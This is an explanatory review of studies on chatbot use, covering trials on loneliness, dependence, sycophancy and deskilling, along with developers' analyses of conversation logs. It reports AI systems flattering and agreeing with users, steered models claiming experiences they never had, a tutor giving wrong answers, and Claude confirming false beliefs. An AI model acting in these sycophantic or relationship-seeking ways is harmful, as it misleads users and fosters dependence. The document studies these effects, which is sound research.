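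The advantage of voice shrank among people who talked for longer. Heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the neutral voice may have offered too little emotional support. An automated classifier detected empathy in 29% of the neutral voice's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 47% for text.

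People given personal prompts became slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but they were less dependent on the chatbot and had less problematic use. Among heavy users, non-personal prompts were associated with greater dependence. One would expect the reverse if people became dependent mainly through intimate conversation. Fang and colleagues speculate that people who use a chatbot for practical advice may come to rely on it for decisions. But the differences were again small, and there were 16 main comparisons (two voices with text and two topics with free choice, each on four outcomes). About one would look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect.

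The comparison between formats could also be biased because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day. People assigned to the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If people who are becoming lonelier talk for longer in any format, and voice adds a minute or two to everyone's conversations, someone who spends six minutes a day on text is an unusually heavy user and probably lonelier than someone who spends six minutes on voice. Comparing them would make voice seem to protect against loneliness even if it helped nobody. The researchers also adjusted for each person's starting scores, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

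### Does heavier use make people lonelier?

The most worrying result from this trial is that, across all nine conditions, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less time spent with other people. The link was strongest for dependence, which was 0.10 points higher for each standard deviation of extra daily use.

Fang and colleagues randomised the format and topic of the conversations, but not how long participants spent talking. Participants had to talk for five minutes and could continue for as long as they liked, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well be lonelier by the fourth and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the conversations did no harm. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month cannot correct for events later in the month.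 The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore consistent with either one causing the other.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can show, at best, that one way of using ChatGPT is better or worse than another. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

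The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use because they wanted to see how it changed once people had some experience of the chatbot. Participants averaged only 1.45 out of 5 at that point. This starting score would already include any dependence that developed in the first few days.

### A dial for how much a model seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled how friendly a chatbot was by changing the model's internal calculations rather than instructing it to be friendly. Instructions are imprecise because models interpret "very friendly" differently, and a participant who finds the chatbot too warm can ask it to stop.

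As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer of the model:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 it is warm and personal, shows emotion and may claim life experiences it has not had. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

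To find v, the researchers used nearly 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. In each training step, they set d to +1 or −1 at random, added d × v to the activations, and adjusted v to reduce

loss = −log σ(0.1 × d × [R(seeking) − R(avoiding)])

R is the logarithm of how many times more likely the vector makes a reply, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls if adding the vector (d = +1) favours the relationship-seeking reply, or if subtracting it (d = −1) favours the avoiding reply. The same vector therefore increases relationship-seeking when added and reduces it when subtracted, and intermediate values of λ give intermediate behaviour.

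Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta has made public. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model hardly changed, whereas models given their style as an instruction changed a great deal.

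The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five values of λ from −1 to +1, to emotional topics or debates about government policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later, bringing the total to 3,534 participants.

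Enjoyment and attachment did not rise steadily with warmth. They generally peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at +1, where the warmth may have seemed excessive. Testing only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed this peak. The researchers also used another language model to score 100 models, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. If that estimate is right, a developer who made such a model somewhat warmer would increase attachment, and users would probably enjoy the change.

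Steering for warmth also increased sycophancy, which rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5 on standard tests. These tests covered a slightly wider range of λ than the trial did. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the model's friendliness from the effect of its readiness to agree.

### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

Under the theory that use changes preferences, one warning sign would be people coming to want an assistant more while enjoying it less. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in some addictions wanting persists after the pleasure has faded.

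Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly by asking participants each week how sad they felt that their conversations had finished. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference in points | Change over four weeks |
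|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |

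By the end of the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjustment for their initial answers. A single session had no such effect a month later.

The average results are consistent with liking falling while wanting rises, but the evidence for the rise in wanting is weaker. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Some sadness at the end of a pleasant daily routine is normal and does not necessarily mean that anyone had become dependent. The faster rise with relationship-seeking versions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

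Kirk and colleagues therefore added a test of behaviour. After the last session, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Within the month-long trial, relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

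The researchers also looked at each person's trend and found that 23% wanted the model more over time while liking it less. About a quarter of people would show this pattern if everyone's answers drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. There was also about one more for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version instead of politics with an avoiding one. The pattern is at most an early sign of dependence, and the trial did not establish that these people met any clinical definition of it.

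Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but a month of use had no measurable effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or on one for loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse on the depression, anxiety and wellbeing score than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). A non-randomised comparison with the single-session trial suggests that this difference arose because the political conversations did some good, not because the emotional ones did harm.

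The trial also partly tests whether memory amplifies dependence. Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, and they saw it as slightly more like a friend. But memory had no effect on how much they liked the model and mostly no effect on attachment. This counts against the idea that memory amplifies dependence, at least over four weeks of short conversations. The model's memory consisted of summaries of those conversations, whereas someone who has used an assistant for a year may have told it far more.

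### Three weeks of advice that always agrees

Ifländer and colleagues suggested that someone who gets used to a frictionless chatbot may find people harder to put up with. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that tested this with 3,075 people in the United States. The researchers included Cheng and Lee, who led the experiments on quarrels. This time they included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. A second step removed any remaining flattery from its replies.

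In the first three studies, participants wanted understanding and reassurance far more from friends and family than from AI, but a sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than a neutral one did. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They also felt less need to talk about the problem further (d = 0.26).

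In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 exchanges, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones.

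After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one (d = 0.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Time spent with other people did not differ between the two groups.

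Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction dropped because participants compared the people in their lives with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 among users of the sycophantic one. The researchers estimate that this narrowing accounts for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, though they did not randomise how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and satisfaction. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants put more blame on the person they had quarrelled with.

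The satisfaction result deserves some caution because the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of the study's four main outcomes. Three of the main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots: how understood people felt by others, how open they were to being wrong, and how highly they rated themselves. The fourth did differ significantly, as people with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family (d = 0.19 compared with the neutral one).

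That preference is similar to the one in the invented example of Daniel, where each reply made him slightly more likely to confide in the assistant. In the real trial, the difference appeared early and persisted across the three weeks. If the effects of each reply were adding up as they did for Daniel, the difference should have kept growing. Perhaps people decide quickly how useful a chatbot is for advice and stay with that judgement, or three weeks may be too short to see slow growth after an early jump.

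In a final study, 500 other people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three exchanges, so the choices reflected first impressions, much like the quick comparisons that developers collect for training. Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions overstate how engaging people will find a warm model a month later.

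The two trials found opposite trends in how understood participants felt. The feeling rose slightly over three weeks with both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but fell over four weeks with every version of Llama in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The trials used different models and topics, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week. Until someone tests both models in the same trial, it is unclear whether people generally tire of a chatbot that seems to understand them.

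### Trials that found no harm or a benefit

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, the most popular companion chatbot in the United States, or playing word games on a device. They found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

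Because this trial's comparison group did not use a chatbot, it can measure the effect of using one, which Fang and colleagues could not. The comparison group played word games for a similar amount of time, which isolates the companion's effect better than a comparison with people who did nothing. If three weeks of Replika usually damaged people's friendships, the trial should have detected it. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, since a two-group trial needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2.

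Guingrich and Graziano also expected that people with a stronger desire for social contact would see the chatbot as more human and report larger effects on their social lives. An average effect close to zero could therefore include some people who benefited from the chatbot and others who were harmed.

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied personal advice from AI. Their main result is the title of their 2025 paper, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no difference in emotional wellbeing between people who used their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. But if people readily act on a chatbot's advice, the quality of that advice matters a great deal. Advice that is good on average may hide a few cases in which someone followed a bad suggestion.

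The clearest benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested it on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are not yet being treated, so part of the difference may come from hope and attention. Even so, the trial is good evidence that weeks of emotional conversation with a chatbot can help people who are unwell.

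An ordinary assistant might not help patients as Therabot did. Therabot's designers wanted to reduce symptoms, while the developer of a general assistant also wants people to like it. The benefit from Therabot is compatible with the harm from sycophancy, because a therapist, human or AI, sometimes has to disagree with a patient.

### Small averages, short trials and dropout

The main effects in the longer trials are small, and the amount of use was small too.

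| Trial | Length | Approximate use per person | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 2.5 hours | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1.7 to 3.3 hours | 91% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84 to 240 exchanges | 84% |

Ruth read about 3,600 replies in six months, at least 15 times as many as anyone in the three-week study of sycophancy. These trials understate the harm to people like her if harm grows with use, but may overstate it if people adapt, as they did to the relationship-seeking versions of Llama. Extending the trends in these trials to six months would be a guess. Enjoyment faded and sadness at parting grew, while the preference for a sycophantic adviser appeared early and then hardly changed.

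A small average effect can also occur when a few people are seriously harmed. Kirk and colleagues ruled out an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the model on a combined score of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. This is strong evidence that a month of short conversations with a warm model does not harm most people, but the trial could still have missed harm on the scale of the earlier example, in which two users in every hundred were badly affected.

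The two trials that checked whether some groups are especially susceptible to sycophancy found little evidence of it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, and Cheng and colleagues found that they varied little with age, personality or experience with AI. But these effects were mild, such as slightly lower satisfaction. People who develop delusions or stop seeing their friends might still have something in common that neither team measured.

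Dropout matters because the people who leave may be those the chatbot affected most. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished. The researchers also excluded people who missed three days in a row or sent very few messages, so the results describe people who kept up a daily habit and leave out anyone who stopped because the conversations upset them.

How much dropout could change a result depends on how many people left. To cancel the 0.20 drop in social satisfaction in the study of sycophancy, the 16% who left would need to have shown an opposite effect of more than one standard deviation, which is implausible. To cancel the engaging voice's 0.15 advantage on dependence in the ChatGPT trial, the 61% who left would need to have shown an opposite effect of less than 0.1, which could easily have happened.

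In all of these trials, the researchers asked people to use a chatbot on a schedule and usually paid them for it. In ordinary life, people decide when to open the app, and someone who is becoming dependent will probably open it more often. A fixed schedule of ten minutes a day limits the increase in use that would be most worrying. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting people who already use a chatbot heavily and asking a randomly chosen half to cut down for several months. If the half who cut down became less lonely than the other half, that would be much better evidence that heavy use causes loneliness than the link between the two in the ChatGPT trial.

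## Studies of skill, judgement and overreliance at school and at work

Skill is easier to measure than loneliness or dependence because researchers can test people without the AI. In several experiments, people did better work while they had an AI system, but once it was taken away they did worse than people who had never had it. An offline evaluation of the system's answers can predict the improvement but not the worse performance afterwards, even if every answer is correct.

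Deskilling means losing a skill one already had. Ruth, who can no longer write to her manager without an assistant, would be an example if she wrote such emails easily in her previous job. A younger colleague who has used an assistant since leaving school may never have learned to write them. Ruth might need only some practice, while her colleague would need teaching. Handing over a task can also be sensible delegation, and few accountants are worse off for having forgotten long division. Whether a user has lost the skill, never learned it or sensibly delegated the task, the transcript looks much the same, with a request followed by a good email.

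Usage statistics have a similar limitation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses Anthropic's data on over four million conversations, in which about 57% of use is classed as working with the AI and 43% as handing tasks over to it. The paper argues that these data show how people use the abilities they have, but not whether they are forming new ones. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

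### Fractions with a chatbot that is always right

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned American adults to solve 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5. They gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so wrong answers could not explain any later difference between the groups. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried the same three further problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), which the researchers took as a sign of lower persistence.

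Much of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants in the AI group who could not do fractions could meet this requirement by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group kept mainly its stronger members.

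In a second experiment with 585 people after exclusions, Liu and colleagues tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%, d = 0.20) but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group. Ignoring the assistant could hardly have helped them learn more than the control group, so the groups must have differed in other ways. The pretest did not detect a difference in ability, but it had only three easy problems.

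People who copied answers probably didn't forget fractions in 15 minutes, but missed the practice the others got or made less effort once the help was gone. Their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying. The experiment therefore shows a small immediate harm from using AI, but does not show whether the harm would grow with daily use.

### The high-school mathematics trial

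The students in the best-known classroom trial had more at stake, because their marks for both the practice problems and the exams counted towards their grades. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes its four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher gave a lesson, and the students practised and then sat an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops.

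The researchers randomised which help students had during practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. A developer who saw only the practice marks would have concluded that both products helped students learn.

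Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and the answers it gave were right only about half the time. The Hechinger Report adds that its arithmetic was wrong in 8% of cases and its method in 42%. Students may therefore have done badly on the exam because they had copied wrong methods, because they had not practised, or both. GPT Tutor dealt with both problems, so the trial can't show which change protected the students. The fraction experiments suggest that correct answers alone would not have been enough to protect them, since people who received correct solutions still did slightly worse afterwards.

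GPT Tutor limited the loss. Students who used it more than doubled their practice marks but did no better on the exam than students who had used a textbook. Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might do more. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure what students remembered months later.

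### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on working programmers as part of Anthropic's research. They randomly assigned 52 people to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

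The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The effect size was large (d = 0.74), but with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

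The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned Trio partly by fixing these errors themselves. If so, the assistant harmed learning by preventing errors, which would also raise its score on a test of code quality.

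They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
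| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The highest score in the table comes from only two people. The study also did not assign participants to patterns, and more curious programmers may ask more questions and learn more with any tool. Still, the table's results are consistent with those from Turkey and the fraction experiments, where people who asked only for answers also did worst.

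Like the students, these programmers were learning something new, so the trial measured a failure to learn rather than deskilling. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although over half had been coding for at least seven years. They took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, and Anthropic says the trial leaves open whether such a score predicts long-term skill.

### Experienced doctors after routine use of AI

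The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and detection software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. This software is not a chatbot, but its use raises the question of what happens to a person's skill when a usually helpful system does part of the work.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was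 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop of that size matters to patients because a missed adenoma may later become cancer. But unlike the trials with students and programmers, the study had no randomised comparison group. According to the review, the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the result. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

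Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least 5 mm:

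| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did no better than before, so their improvement with AI did not last. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and the inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

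The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The confidence interval for Norway's experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so both results are compatible with an effect somewhat smaller than the Polish estimate. Timing may also matter, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about how quickly skills recover, but less reassuring for a hospital that plans to keep the software and sometimes work without it.

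Early training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures in their later, independent work. However, the study used past records from only six doctors.

### Do the losses build up over years?

Records of practice can cover much longer periods than a trial. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a competitive programming website that does not enforce any restriction on AI. Yao linked these users to the entrants in two international contests that ban AI and supervise people in person.

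Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution even if one used AI to support her practice and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao finds patterns consistent with supervised qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. The data are observational, and people who practise hard may differ in talent or ambition from those who don't. Few office workers face a similar supervised test, so their employers may not find out whether they have been using AI to support practice or to replace it.

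If losses built up steadily, longer studies should tend to find worse results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found no significant link between the length of an intervention and its effect. This is only weak evidence that losses don't build up, because longer and shorter studies also differ in their subjects, tools and tests. A better design would keep the same students in randomised groups for several years and periodically test them without AI.

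### When people stop checking

Overreliance can grow out of sensible behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Priya uses an assistant to write spreadsheet formulas. Checking a formula takes two minutes, and a mistake that she misses costs an hour. Checking is worth her time as long as the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. If she starts with no idea how reliable the assistant is, a standard estimate of the chance that its next formula is wrong is

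(mistakes seen + 1) / (formulas checked + 2)

After 29 correct formulas, the estimate is 1 in 31 and she stops checking. If a mistake then comes to light, the estimate rises to 2 in 32, and she should check again until she has seen another 29 correct formulas. On this account, one visible error should make her more careful for a while, but not lead her to give up the assistant.

The calculation leaves out three things. Once Priya stops checking, she learns only of mistakes that become obvious without a check, so a long period with no known mistakes is weak evidence of reliability. Her 29 correct formulas may also have been easy ones. Bastani and colleagues warn in an early version of their paper that users often can't predict whether a model will do well on a new task that resembles an old one. Checking also gave her practice at spotting mistakes, so the longer she goes without it, the less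 likely she is to recognise one.

The experiments give some hints about how people come to rely on AI. Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial started by asking one or two questions and had handed over all the coding before their 35 minutes were up. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was more convenient, and those who asked did worse after it was removed.

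Errors reduce reliance only if people notice them. The students in Turkey kept copying from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, probably because they could not spot its mistakes. When people do notice errors, they may use a tool too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the software did not help experienced doctors, and note that false alarms can be exhausting. But none of these studies planted an error after a run of correct answers, so they can't show how far trust falls after an error or how quickly it returns. An experiment could vary the number of correct answers before the first mistake and count how many later answers people check.

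People are not very good at judging how much they depend on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may overestimate how useful a model is to them and misjudge their dependence on it. In Turkey, students with GPT Base believed they had learned as much as the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students were too optimistic. The programmers were more perceptive. Those with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Their experience may have helped them judge, or the fact that they answered after taking the quiz. A developer who asks users whether an assistant helps them learn could therefore get favourable answers from people whose learning it has harmed.

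### If the tool is always there

Someone might argue that these findings don't matter as long as people keep using AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking satellite navigation to a decline in spatial skills, yet most drivers would not give it up. On this view, testing people without AI is as artificial as testing how well they can drive to a new address without a map.

The reply is right about many skills, but it depends on how often the tool is available and how much it helps. Let *p* be a doctor's original detection rate, *q* the rate with AI and *r* the lower rate without AI after deskilling. Patients are better off on average only if the share of examinations with AI is greater than

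(p − r) / (q − r)

If we take the Polish figures at face value (28.4% for *p* and 22.4% for *r*) and assume that AI raises detection to 32.4%, an invented number, patients are better off overall only if AI is used in more than 60% of examinations. Deskilling would do no harm on average if AI were used in every examination. With AI in half of them, patients would be worse off overall, even though the software helped whenever it was on. If AI does not improve on the doctor's original rate, as with the experienced doctors in Norway, any deskilling causes a net loss unless the software is always on.

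Averages also matter less when the tool fails at a critical moment. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use less so they could still fly when it failed. An office worker can usually wait if an AI assistant goes down for an afternoon, but a pilot has to take over immediately.

The reply is weakest where a person's job is to catch the tool's mistakes. A programmer who approves AI-written code needs to be able to debug, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this also gives the reviewer less practice at finding them. Someone who learned to debug before using AI may still recognise a subtle fault years later, but a beginner who has always had an assistant has no earlier skill to rely on. An employer who sees only the finished code may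 have no reason to provide training.

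## What conversation records from deployed systems show

In the longer trials, researchers told people how often to use a chatbot and, in many cases, what to talk about. Developers have records of what people do without such instructions. Records of millions of ordinary conversations probably include many people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a night, while a trial of a thousand people may include none.

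### How developers study chats without reading them

Developers use language models as classifiers to label each conversation according to written definitions, because employees could not read millions of conversations and users would not want them to.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI built to detect signs of emotional use in conversations. Five look for broad themes in a whole conversation, such as loneliness or possible dependence. The other 20 look for specific signs, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey", and run only if a related theme has been detected. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but the system misses specific signs when the first five classifiers miss the related theme.

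According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the system kept only the labels, not the text. The researchers linked the labels to internal user numbers, so they could follow the same people for months without reading their messages.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's tool Clio to look for conversations that might leave people less in control of their own lives. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest and described the behaviour it found. Clio then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, with illustrative rather than exact quotations. Privacy restrictions meant the researchers could only analyse each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish one person who showed distress in ten weekly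 chats from ten people who each did so once.

Both systems make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). But a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Who uses ChatGPT emotionally

Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations (over 4 million in another version of the abstract). They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional use. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

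The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day. Power users showed more signs of emotion on every classifier. Even so, among about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English, most signs appeared in under 1% of the typical person's conversations. These signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI notes that the effects of such concentrated use may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

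The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, and power users were only slightly more likely to do so than randomly sampled users. Among the roughly 400 respondents who held most of their conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often expressed affection or sought support in their chats. In the accompanying four-week trial, people who started out lonelier also showed more signs of emotion. These results suggest that a person's view of the chatbot and their circumstances matter as well as their hours of use. However, the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

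Phang and colleagues followed power users of ChatGPT for up to three months to see whether their conversations became more emotional. For most of those with at least 14 days of use, signs of emotion in their conversations stayed level or became less frequent, while for a small group they became more frequent. This counts against the idea that heavy use generally makes people's conversations more emotional. But people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which for some may have been an unusually bad day, so their conversations might have become less emotional afterwards whatever ChatGPT did. For those who became more emotional, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the change.

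### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem. They also looked for evidence that a problem had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

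| Type of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms false or doubtful beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

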